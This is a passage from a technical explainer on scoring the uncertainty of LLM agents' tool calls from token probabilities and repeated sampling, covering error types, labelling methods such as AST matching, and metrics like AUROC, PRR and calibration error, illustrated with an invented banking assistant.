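# Token probabilities and repeated sampling as signals of wrong tool calls in LLM agents

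## Tool calls, token probabilities and the ways a call can be wrong

A large language model (LLM) produces text, and an LLM agent is a program that turns some of that text into actions, such as searching the web, reading a database, sending an email or paying a bill. The model requests each action by writing a tool call (also "function call"), a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software then executes the call. A wrong call may only misinform the user, but it may also do something that can't be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives transferring money and deleting data as examples. It is therefore useful to estimate, before a call runs, how likely it is to be wrong. Two kinds of evidence are available at that point without knowing the right call: the probabilities that the model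 gave to the pieces of text in the call, and how much the call changes when the model writes it several times.

### From a request to a running tool

Take an invented banking assistant with three tools. The developer describes them to the model, here in shortened form:

```
send_money(recipient, amount, currency)      Transfer money to a saved contact.
request_money(recipient, amount, currency)   Ask a saved contact to pay the customer.
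get_balance(account)                         Return the balance of an account.
```

The customer writes, "Send Maria the 40 euros I owe her." The model replies:

```
[send_money(recipient="Maria Lopez", amount=40, currency="EUR")]
```

The format of a tool call varies between models. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* shows a call as raw text, with an opening marker, the tool's name, the arguments in braces and a closing marker. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application receives the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a common data format. Tool descriptions are also text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, and bills them as input. The model therefore chooses a tool based on its text description and generates the call the same way it generates a sentence.

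Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model writes tool calls and the application runs them. The application sends the model the request and the tool descriptions, and the model answers with one or more calls. The application runs these and sends back the results with the conversation so far. The model then either writes more calls, which repeats the loop, or writes its final answer. An uncertainty score is useful after the model writes a call and before the call runs, when the application can still choose to run it, hold it back or ask the customer a question. Some tools don't give the application this chance. Anthropic runs its web search and code execution tools on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the developer sees them.

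### How a model picks each piece of text

Models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose the prompt lists three contacts named Maria, and the model has written the call as far as `recipient="Maria`. Suppose also that each surname is a single token and all other tokens have negligible probability.

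| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez | 3 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Rossi | 1 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Klein | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 |
| *Entropy of the column* | | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The last row condenses each distribution into one number, its entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible next tokens:

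H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

At T = 1 the three terms are 0.143, 0.248 and 0.133, which add up to an entropy of 0.52. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With three candidates, its maximum is ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The logits are the same in every column, so an entropy value is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

The model still has to write one token. Under greedy decoding, which developers select by setting the temperature to 0, it always writes the most probable one. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 about 84 draws in 100 give Lopez. Greedy decoding would write Lopez every time, and the finished call would show no more uncertainty than one for a customer who knows only one Maria. The uncertainty is visible only to someone who reads the 0.844, or who samples the call repeatedly and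 sees Rossi and Klein in some of the results. Not every provider offers the greedy option. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at temperature 1 because temperature 0 was unavailable for it.

The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. This is the probability that the model writes that exact text, and it can be high even when the call is wrong. For example, if the customer meant Maria Rossi and the logit for Lopez had been 10, the entropy would have been close to zero and the money would still have gone to the wrong person.

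A score that uses a token probability such as the 0.844 requires white-box access, which means access to the model's token probabilities or internal states. Some methods use the internal states. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) decodes a rough draft of the call from every layer of the network, compares each draft with the final call, and trains a small classifier on the similarities. Black-box access means that only the returned text is available. Repeated sampling needs only black-box access, so it can be used with the many commercial interfaces that hide token probabilities.

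### What can go wrong, and where it shows

Published lists of tool-call errors overlap considerably but differ in places. *ToolScan* (2024) classifies a missing required argument as a wrong value, while *CRITICTOOL* (2025) classifies it as a wrong argument name. The table below combines their main error types with the errors of calling a tool too readily and not calling one at all. Its last column draws on Ye and colleagues, who identified which tokens in a call determine whether it is right.

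| Error | In the banking example | Where the model makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | `request_money` in place of `send_money` | Tokens of the tool's name |
| Wrong argument name | `to=` in place of `recipient=` | Tokens of the argument's name |
| Wrong argument value | `amount=400` | Tokens of the value |
| Wrong number of calls | The same transfer twice, or one transfer where the customer asked for two | The punctuation that ends the list of calls or continues it |
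| Call when no tool fits | `send_money` in reply to a question about mortgage rates | First token of the call |
| Needed call left out | "Done, Maria has her money", and no call | Nowhere in a call, since there is none |

Ye and colleagues give a real example of a wrong argument name. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was asked to look up the market value of Auguste Rodin's sculptures with a tool that takes a sculpture and an artist, and it added `year=1882`. Software can catch this kind of error without probabilities. OpenAI's strict mode makes every call conform to the tool's description, which rules out invented argument names and wrong types. It doesn't catch a wrong value like `amount=400`, because that call still conforms. Wrong values also vary the most in how much harm they do. Subramani and colleagues contrast a question about Serena Williams that leads to a lookup for Venus Williams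 with a request to remove a file named slash.txt that leads to `rm -rf /`, a command to erase the whole file system.

Calls that should not have been made at all are a harder group, because the right reply is something other than a call. *When2Call* (2025) gives a model four options: write a call, ask for more information, say that it cannot help, or answer directly. If the customer had written only "Send Maria what I owe her", the assistant should ask how much. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, models tend to make up a plausible value in that situation. How often they do so varies widely. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 conversations in which the user had left out a required argument. Qwen3-8B asked a question at some point in 84% of them, while Hammer-2.1-7B, a model of similar size, did so in 0.5%.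 One value that models invented was the string "my_token", in a field meant for a login credential.

Zhao and colleagues took their conversations from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025). It also has 240 requests that the one available tool cannot satisfy. The eight models that Ye and colleagues tested each wrote a call anyway for between 37 and 215 of these requests. These unwarranted calls have token probabilities, so they can be scored like any other call. Correct refusals contain no call to score, so Ye and colleagues had to leave them out of their evaluation.

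For every error in the table except the last, the call therefore contains a token that the model chose wrongly, and one can read that token's probability. Experiments have to show whether that probability is low, since the model may well give "my_token" a probability near 1.

Scoring a model's calls cannot catch a needed call that the model leaves out, and this error is common. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, each built so that the tool's result contradicted what a model would probably remember. A task counted as skipped if the record contained no executed call. Skip rates ranged from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. On 250 control tasks that needed no tool, 17 of the 19 models made an unnecessary call at most 1.6% of the time; the exceptions were two Llama 3.1 models, at 78% and 98%. Most of these models therefore skipped needed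 calls more often than they made unnecessary ones. A check could instead score the first token of the reply, where the model began a sentence rather than a call, but it would have to score every reply, including those that rightly contain no call.

It is also less clear what counts as an error, because whether a call was needed depends on what the model could have done without it. On a task of describing people and things from real chat logs, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Picking the better of the search and no-search answers to each question, with hindsight, would have scored 0.94. Searching made some answers better and others worse, and the model was poor at telling which.

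### A right call can still bring back a wrong result

Suppose the assistant calls `get_balance` correctly, but the bank's system returns yesterday's figure. The customer gets a wrong answer that no score computed from the call could have detected. *CRITICTOOL* separates such failures of the tool's environment, including timeouts and missing permissions, from the model's own errors. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports a subtler problem in which agents that retrieve evidence become severely overconfident because that evidence is noisy.

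Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, work out how the two kinds of uncertainty fit together. Write x for the user's prompt, a for the tool call, z for the tool's result and y for the final answer. The model writes the call from the prompt, the tool produces a result from the call, and the model writes the answer from the prompt and the result:

p(y, z, a | x) = p(y | z, x) · p(z | a) · p(a | x)

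The entropy of the final answer then splits into five terms:

H(y | x) = H(y | z, x) + [H(z | a) − H(z | y, a)] + [H(a | x) − H(a | x, y)]

The three positive terms are the uncertainty of the answer given the tool's result, of the result itself, and of the call. The two negative terms measure how much uncertainty about the result and the call remains once the answer is known, and they are very hard to compute. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy remove them with two assumptions. The first is that the answer follows almost directly from the tool's result, so one can infer the result from the answer and H(z | y, a) is close to zero. The second is that the prompt already contains everything the call needs, so seeing the answer adds nothing about the call, and H(a | x) and H(a | x, y) cancel. This leaves H(y | z, x) + H(z | a), which no longer includes the uncertainty of the call.

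They tested this sum on questions about iris flowers that a model could answer only by calling a classifier. With Llama 3 8B, a random right answer had a lower uncertainty than a random wrong one 84.5% of the time. The figure was 80.6% using the tool's entropy alone and 61.5% using the entropy of the final answer alone. Most of the signal thus came from the tool, as expected, because the classifier was a lookup table built to return a random class for half the questions and to report its own uncertainty exactly. Few real tools report any such uncertainty. The method also helps little when an agent's tools execute calls exactly as given. A payment system that sends 400 euros on request has no uncertainty of its own, so all the uncertainty is in H(a | x), the term that the approximation removes.

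Research on that term is recent. The scores come from question answering and other free-text tasks, where researchers rated an answer by its sequence likelihood (the product of its token probabilities), by self-consistency (the share of repeated samples that agree with the most common answer) or by semantic entropy (the entropy over groups of samples that mean the same thing). Systematic tests on tool calls date from 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, Subramani and colleagues described tool calls as a new setting for confidence estimation and tested their method on three small Llama models and 50 tools. Ye and colleagues later compared token-probability and repeated-sampling scores on eight open models of up to 12 billion parameters.

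## Labelling calls and grading an uncertainty score

To test whether an uncertainty score predicts errors, researchers collect a model's calls on a set of requests, label each call as correct or wrong, and measure how well the score separates the two groups. Every labelling method mislabels some calls, which makes this measurement less accurate.

### Deciding whether a call was correct

The usual method compares the model's call with a reference call prepared in advance. A parser turns each call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which records the function's name and the value of each named argument, and a checker compares these records. Unlike a comparison of the raw text, AST matching treats a `send_money` call that gives the amount before the recipient the same as one that gives it after. Patil and colleagues built BFCL around this method, which scales to thousands of functions because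 the calls don't have to be run. The label covers the model's whole reply, so if a customer asks for two transfers and the model gets one wrong, the whole reply is labelled wrong. *UniACE* (2026) restates BFCL's rules for an LLM judge and requires the exact number of calls as well as the exact function and argument names.

AST matching still rejects some calls that would have worked. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) compared BFCL's checker with a more lenient one of their own, using GPT-5.3-chat's calls on five datasets. BFCL's checker rejected a book search because its two keywords were in the opposite order to the reference. It also rejected a call that left out a page number whose default value was already right, and a date written as "15 June" instead of "15th June". On 2,351 single-turn BFCL requests, the lenient checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's had rejected,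 and rejected 6 that BFCL's had accepted. This raises the model's accuracy only from 84.1% to 86.7%, but it matters more for testing an uncertainty score, because the 67 calls are about 18% of all those that BFCL's checker labelled wrong. BFCL's checker also transfers badly to other data. On 60,000 requests from the xLAM dataset, the same model's accuracy was 17% with BFCL's checker and 82% with the lenient one.

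The reference can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of the 506 reference calls in ConFETTI, a dataset of conversations by human annotators. One of those calls contained the number of the user's checking account, although the user had asked about a savings account. Subramani and colleagues accepted only exact matches with references that GPT-3.5-turbo had produced using feedback from running the tools, so their labels could contain both kinds of mistake.

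One can instead run the call and check the result, which *APIGen* (2024) describes as BFCL's other main form of evaluation. A search with reordered keywords then passes, but the tool has to be available. According to *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), BFCL's tests on live web services were brittle because services became unavailable or limited the number of calls. A wrong call can also return the expected result. For example, if a customer has two accounts with the same balance, calling `get_balance` on the wrong account still returns the right figure.

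When a tool changes a database or file system, a state check compares the result with the expected state. BFCL does this in simulated environments for its multi-turn conversations. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 agent runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, including 40 of 200 from BFCL. In a set of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, 20 of the 25 failures were state mismatches. Some occurred because the agent left out an action, and others because of differences as small as punctuation. State checks can also pass a run that achieved nothing. In a τ²-Bench task, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning either. The run passed because the database was expected to stay the same.

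A unit test checks a single fact, such as whether a transfer of 40 euros to Maria now exists. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark largely from such tests, and its verdicts matched those of experts on 401 of 420 runs. The other 19 were runs that the benchmark failed but the experts accepted. But a unit test covers only what its author thought of, so the test for Maria's transfer would also pass a run that sent another 40 euros to Klein.

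State checks and unit tests suit whole runs, where different sequences of calls can reach the same outcome. AST matching is more practical for labelling single calls, and Ye and colleagues used it to compare uncertainty scores.

### The BFCL tasks

The requests came from five BFCL tasks, which differ in how many tools the model can choose from and how many calls it has to write.

| Task | Requests | Tools offered | Correct reply | Example |
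|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 400 | One | One call | Find the area of a triangle |
| Multiple | 200 | Several | One call | Find a triangle's properties, with a circle tool also on offer |
| Parallel | 200 | Only those needed | Several calls | Play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and Maroon 5 for 15 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 200 | Some not needed | Several calls | Look up a sculpture's value and events in French history |
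| Irrelevance | 240 | One, unsuitable | No call | Find the area of a triangle with a body-mass-index tool |

These 1,240 requests are part of the benchmark, which has 4,133 items in Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* listing. Ye and colleagues dropped replies that did not parse as calls, because software cannot execute them and they can do no harm. On average, these were 3.4% of replies to the four answerable tasks.

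Irrelevance tasks need different treatment because a correct refusal contains no call to score, which leaves only mistaken calls. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that answered "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" by calling `lawsuit_search`. Because there were no correct calls to compare these with, Ye and colleagues added them to the calls from the answerable tasks. The resulting mixture varies by model, with Qwen2.5-0.5B contributing almost six times as many mistaken calls as Qwen3-4B.

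### Ranking calls and holding some back

Suppose the banking assistant has written eight calls, and a method has given each one a confidence between 0 and 1. In each row, the last column shows the accuracy if the assistant runs that call and all the calls above it, and holds back the rest.

| | Call | Confidence | Label | Accuracy of calls run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance of checking account | 0.99 | Correct | 1/1 = 100% |
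| 2 | 40 euros to Maria Lopez | 0.97 | Correct | 2/2 = 100% |
| 3 | 25 euros to the wrong Maria | 0.95 | Wrong | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | Request 15 euros from a friend | 0.90 | Correct | 3/4 = 75% |
| 5 | Balance of savings account | 0.85 | Correct | 4/5 = 80% |
| 6 | 400 euros in place of 40 | 0.70 | Wrong | 4/6 = 67% |
| 7 | Request 60 euros from a friend | 0.60 | Correct | 5/7 = 71% |
| 8 | Transfer in reply to a mortgage question | 0.40 | Wrong | 5/8 = 63% |

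The most common measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random correct call has a lower uncertainty u than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(u_correct < u_wrong) + ½ P(u_correct = u_wrong)

The five correct calls and three wrong calls (3, 6 and 8) form 15 pairs of one correct and one wrong call. When the calls are ranked from least to most uncertain, two correct calls rank above call 3, four rank above call 6, and all five rank above call 8. The correct call ranks higher in 11 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.73. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

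A risk-coverage curve shows the benefit of holding calls back (abstention), which AUROC does not directly measure. It plots risk, the share of executed calls that are wrong, against coverage, the share of all calls that are executed. In the example, holding back the three least confident calls raises accuracy from 63% to 80%, though one of the three is correct. Holding back a fourth lowers accuracy to 75%, because that call is also correct and the transfer to the wrong Maria still runs. Ye and colleagues plotted accuracy instead of risk. With one of their better scores, holding back the most uncertain 30% of replies raised average accuracy from 79% to 86% on Parallel-Multiple. How many calls to hold back depends on how harmful a wrong call is compared with an unnecessary refusal.

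The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) condenses part of this curve into one number. It compares the score with an oracle, an imaginary judge that always holds back wrong calls first:

PRR@k = (A_random − A_score) / (A_random − A_oracle)

Each A is the area under the curve of the error rate among calls that still run, as the share held back rises from 0 to k%. Holding back calls at random leaves the expected error rate at 3/8, or 0.375. In the example, the score lowers this rate by 0.089, 0.042, 0.175 and 0.125 after holding back one, two, three and four calls, and the oracle lowers it by 0.089, 0.208, 0.375 and 0.375. Summing these reductions to approximate the differences in area gives a PRR@50% of 0.43/1.05, or 0.41, so the score achieves about two-fifths of the possible reduction in errors. PRR@30% covers only the range in which an assistant holds back at most 30% of its calls. PRR@30%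 is often more relevant than AUROC, which also depends on the order of calls that would run in any case.

All these measures are noisy when errors are rare. In Ye and colleagues' test, the models got about 90% of the 200 Multiple requests right, which left about 20 wrong calls per model. The standard error of one model's AUROC on that task was about 0.07, so a difference of 0.02 between two scores means little. On the four answerable tasks combined, the standard error was about 0.025.

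### Calibration

A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the calls with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts calls into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of calls:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

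If the eight calls are split into two bins at a confidence of 0.8, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.932 and an accuracy of 0.8. The lower bin has an average confidence of 0.567 and an accuracy of 0.333. The ECE is 5/8 × 0.132 + 3/8 × 0.233 = 0.17. With ten bins of equal width, the same calls give an ECE of 0.31. Smooth ECE reduces this dependence on bins by estimating accuracy at each confidence level from a weighted average of nearby calls, using a formula to set the width of the neighbourhood from the data. Both versions need a score that can be interpreted as a probability, which rules out scores such as the entropy of a set of samples.

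A well-calibrated score can still fail to rank correct calls above wrong ones. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a score that assigns 0.7 to every call from a model that is right 70% of the time. The score's calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of calls is tied. With any threshold, the agent would run either all of the calls or none of them.

Ranking can also be good while calibration is bad. Dividing the eight confidences by ten doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.73 and the PRR is also unchanged. But the average confidence falls to 0.08, although 63% of the calls are right, and the ten-bin ECE rises to 0.55. Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. With enough labelled calls, one can map the scores onto realistic probabilities without changing their order, but no such mapping can separate calls that have the same score.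 Ye and colleagues therefore treat ranking as the main criterion for abstention and calibration as secondary.

### Testing on the right mixture of tasks

One can compute a model's accuracy on a mixture of tasks by averaging its accuracy on each, weighted by how common the task is. This doesn't work for AUROC, because a mixture also contains pairs in which the correct call comes from one task and the wrong call from another. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) analysed such cross-group pairs. For two tasks:

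AUROC = a₁b₁A₁₁ + a₂b₂A₂₂ + a₁b₂A₁₂ + a₂b₁A₂₁

Here aᵢ is the share of correct calls that come from task i, bⱼ is the share of wrong calls that come from task j, and Aᵢⱼ is the chance that a correct call from task i has lower uncertainty than a wrong call from task j.

Suppose the banking assistant handles equal numbers of balance lookups and transfers, and half of each are wrong. Within each task, every wrong call has a higher uncertainty than every correct one, but every transfer also has a higher uncertainty than every lookup. Then A₁₁, A₂₂ and A₁₂ are 1, A₂₁ is 0, and the AUROC over both tasks together is 0.75. With a single threshold, the assistant cannot run the correct transfers without also running the wrong lookups. With four equally common tasks separated in the same way, the AUROC would be 0.625.

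The mix of tasks in a test set matters most when comparing uncertainty scores, because it can change which score has the higher AUROC. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, examined 35 scores on 11,019 answers by one language model to four sets of questions. In 66 of the 595 possible pairs, one score had the higher AUROC on all four sets but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them. They searched every possible mixture, including ones that no deployment would have, so the result shows that such reversals can happen but doesn't measure how often they will. When Ye and colleagues combined the answerable BFCL tasks, average AUROC stayed about the same as on the separate tasks. A developer should still test on the mixture of requests that the agent will receive, unless the agent can have a separate threshold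 for each task, in which case only the ranking within each task matters.

### Comparing with length alone

Longer replies have more room for error, and many uncertainty scores rise with length because they add a term for each token. A score may therefore do well only because it measures length. Comparing it with a baseline that uses only the reply's token count can reveal this.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that label errors unrelated to the uncertainty score only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that correlate with the score favour some methods over others. In their question-answering tests, answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, which favours short answers. Length came last when the labels came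 from an LLM judge, which agreed better with human annotators. Labels for tool calls could have a similar bias, because BFCL's checker handles lists and nested objects badly, and these also make calls longer.

The effect of length looks small within individual BFCL tasks. Ye and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58 for length alone within tasks, and 0.64 on the mixture of Multiple and Parallel-Multiple. Replies with several calls are longer and more often wrong, so the token count partly identifies the harder task. The best general-purpose score reached 0.77 on the same mixture. Its 0.13 lead over the token count is a fairer measure of what it adds than its lead over guessing.

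## Computing uncertainty from token probabilities

Software that runs a language model can return the log probability of each token in a tool call, and usually those of a few of the most probable alternatives. To turn these values into one uncertainty score per call, a developer has to choose which tokens to include, how to measure uncertainty at each token, and how to combine the measurements. Computing the score doesn't require sampling the model again.

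### Uncertainty at a single token

The simplest measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the token that the model wrote:

NLL = −ln p(written token)

A token's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0 when its probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In the example of the three Marias, Lopez has a probability of 0.844 and an NLL of 0.17 nats, while Rossi has a probability of 0.114 and an NLL of 2.17 nats. The nat is the unit when NLL is computed with natural logarithms.

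Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are across the possible next tokens. It equals the average NLL of those tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which token the model writes. If the model samples Rossi instead of Lopez, the NLL rises from 0.17 to 2.17 because Rossi is the more surprising token, but the entropy is 0.52 either way.

The probability margin is p₁ − p₂, the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. For the surname it is 0.73. A small margin means the second token is almost as probable as the first. The margin does not account for any other candidates.

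Exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but a log typically contains only the K most probable ones. Truncated entropy uses these alone, after rescaling them to add up to 1:

TE@K = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ, where qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + … + p_K)

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) logged the top five tokens and converted this entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1, calculated as 1 − TE@K / ln K. Truncation omits some of the uncertainty. With K = 2, for example, the entropy of the surname falls from 0.52 to 0.37 because Klein is excluded.

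The measures can disagree about which of two tokens is more uncertain, as in this comparison of two invented distributions:

| | Two equal options | One option and a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50, and fifty tokens at 0.01 each |
| NLL of the top token | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.49 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 2.65 |
| Truncated entropy, K = 5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The long-tailed case has much higher entropy than the other case but lower truncated entropy, because its top five tokens hold only 54% of the probability. A developer can detect this problem by adding up the logged probabilities and checking how far the total falls below 1. The gap should usually be small in tool calls, where Ye and colleagues measured an average token probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to general-knowledge questions. Long tails are more likely in free-text arguments,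 such as the wording of a search query.

Exact entropy is also harder to log. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use a Python interpreter, a web search and an image zoom. Their method, AXPO, finds failed attempts in which the model was unsure of its tool call and makes the model write the call again. The serving software returned the probability of each written token with little overhead, whereas exact entropy would have required either another pass through the model or the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position. They therefore used the mean probability of the call's tokens. On failed attempts, its correlation with exact entropy was 0.843 by Pearson's measure and 0.835 by Spearman's, which compares ranks.

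That figure supports the low-compute measure less firmly than it seems to. Each data point was an average over one training step, so the correlation shows that the two measures moved together during training, but not that they would rank individual calls in the same order. In a separate test that bears more directly on individual calls, Kang and colleagues chose the calls to rewrite at random instead of by low confidence, and the trained model's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 53.9% to 51.0%.

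### From tokens to a call

Ye and colleagues compared three ways of combining the NLLs of a greedily decoded call with L tokens:

MAX = maxₜ NLLₜ

AVG = (1/L) Σₜ NLLₜ

G-NLL = Σₜ NLLₜ

The probability of the whole text is exp(−G-NLL), and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is exp(−AVG). The table shows all three measures for invented replies from the banking assistant. Doubtful tokens have a probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.999, except in the last row, where every token has 0.99.

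| Reply | Tokens | MAX | AVG | G-NLL | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer, doubtful surname | 20 | 0.51 | 0.026 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| One transfer, doubtful surname and amount | 20 | 0.51 | 0.052 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| Three transfers, one doubtful surname | 60 | 0.51 | 0.009 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Three transfers, slight doubt everywhere | 60 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The maximum depends only on the most uncertain token, so if the surname is already in doubt, smaller doubt about the amount doesn't change it. Length affects the maximum only because a longer reply has more chances to contain a highly uncertain token.

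Averaging uncertainty over tokens makes longer replies look more certain. Adding two transfers that the model is sure of cuts the mean by almost two-thirds, although the reply is no more likely to be right. A long text argument that the model copies from the request also lowers the mean.

The sum includes each token's uncertainty in full, but it also penalises longer replies. The reply with slight uncertainty at every token gets a higher G-NLL than the reply with one very uncertain surname, even though no single token in the first reply would look suspicious. Some length penalty is reasonable, but the total also includes tokens that have no bearing on whether the call is right, such as brackets.

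As a compromise, a machine translation formula from Google divides the sum by ((5 + L)/6)^0.6 instead of by L. Going from 20 tokens to 60 then multiplies the divisor by 1.8 rather than 3. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested the formula on category names in text classification, where it gave one model the best ranking of right and wrong labels in the study. On tool calls, Ye and colleagues found that the plain sum usually ranked best of the three, often by a small margin.

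### Tool names that begin alike

It is tempting to measure doubt about the choice of tool at the first token of the tool's name. Suppose that a model answering a question about tomorrow's weather gives a probability of 0.70 to `get_weather`, 0.25 to `get_forecast` and 0.05 to `set_alarm`. The entropy over the three names is

−(0.70 ln 0.70 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.746 nats

However, the model chooses a tool name token by token. If `get` is one token, the model first chooses between `get` and `set`, then between `_weather` and `_forecast`.

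| Position | Options | Entropy | Chance of reaching it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | `get` 0.95, `set` 0.05 | 0.199 | 1 | 0.1985 |
| Token after `get` | `_weather` 0.737, `_forecast` 0.263 | 0.576 | 0.95 | 0.5475 |
| Whole name | | | | 0.7460 |

Nearly three-quarters of the uncertainty appears at the token after `get`. A developer who reads only the first token would put the model's confidence in its choice at 95%, although the model gives `get_weather` a probability of 0.70. If all three names began with `get`, the first token would show no uncertainty about which tool to call. Tool names often share a first word because programmers tend to begin them with the same few verbs. If the tools include both `get_weather` and `get_weather_alerts`, the model chooses between them at the token after `get_weather`, which is either an opening bracket or `_alerts`.

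Summing over all the tokens of the name fixes this for NLL: −ln 0.95 − ln 0.737 = 0.36, which is −ln 0.70. Entropy is harder to fix because the log covers only the path the model took. It contains the alternatives to `_weather`, but no information about what the model would have written after `set`.

Cook and Song addressed the same problem in text classification, where the opposite labels "very positive" and "very negative" start with the same token. They arranged all the labels in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two labels diverge, and ran the model along every branch. In one version, they rescaled the probabilities at each fork so that they added up to 1, then multiplied them along each path to get a probability for each label. An application knows its list of tools, so it could do the same with their names.

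Running every branch takes time, but most tokens in a tree are not forks, so Cook and Song's "decision-only" scoring skips tokens that have no alternative. On a set of banking questions with 77 labels, this removed 96% of the decoding steps, and across eleven open models it performed about as well as scoring the full labels. They also tried replacing each label with a single letter, which removes shared tokens. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average, so renaming tools A, B and C is probably a poor solution.

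### Which tokens to score

The weakness of G-NLL is that it also adds up doubt about punctuation. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with the reply about Rodin's sculptures that contained the unneeded argument `year=1882`. Nearly all the reply's tokens had a probability close to 1. The few exceptions included `year`, where the mistake began, and `=["`, for which the main alternative was `=['`, which differs only in the quotation mark. Doubt about `year` is a useful warning, but the choice of quotation mark doesn't affect whether the call is right.

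They therefore defined semantically meaningful tokens as those where the model has to decide between options that probably lead to a right or a wrong call. There are six classes:

| What the token decides | Tokens in the Rodin reply |
|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool or refuse | The opening `[` |
| Which tool to call | `history`, `get` |
| Which argument to fill in | `country`, `artist`, `year` |
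| Which value to give it | `France`, `War`, the digits of 1882 |
| Whether to write another call | The punctuation after a call, `),` or `)]` |
| Whether to add another argument | The punctuation after a value |

The developer ignores all other tokens, including equals signs and the later parts of tool names, then computes the maximum, mean or sum of the remaining tokens' scores. For G-NLL, excluding tokens this way left the ranking of calls essentially unchanged and improved calibration.

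A short set of rules picks out these tokens without access to the right answer. For Python-style calls, the program goes through the reply from left to right, checking each token and the two before it. It keeps the first token of the reply and any token that contains a round bracket or a comma. A value starts after an equals sign and continues until the next bracket or comma. An argument name starts after an opening round bracket or after the comma that follows a value. A tool name starts after the opening square bracket or after the comma between two calls.

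The rules keep only the first token of each tool name, which works when that token identifies the tool. But `get_weather` and `get_forecast` both start with `get`, so the program would keep `get`, with an NLL of 0.05, and drop `_weather`, with an NLL of 0.31. Scoring every token at which two of the available names still differ, as in Cook and Song's tree, would avoid this. The published rules also cut a text value short at a comma. In "Rent for March, sorry it is late", they treat "sorry" as an argument name and ignore the words after it. A developer with free-text arguments would do better to use a parser to find the positions of names and values.

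Calls in JSON need different rules, because colons and quotation marks separate their parts. Ye and colleagues' version for Ministral-8B starts at the token two places after a colon, where a name or value begins, and keeps every token until the next quotation mark, so it keeps the whole tool name. Writing such rules for a new format takes little effort. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their Python rules and ten example replies in each format, and asked it to write the JSON version. Its program kept 57% of Ministral's tokens, compared with 54% for theirs, and the average difference in AUROC was 0.001.

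### Raw logits as evidence

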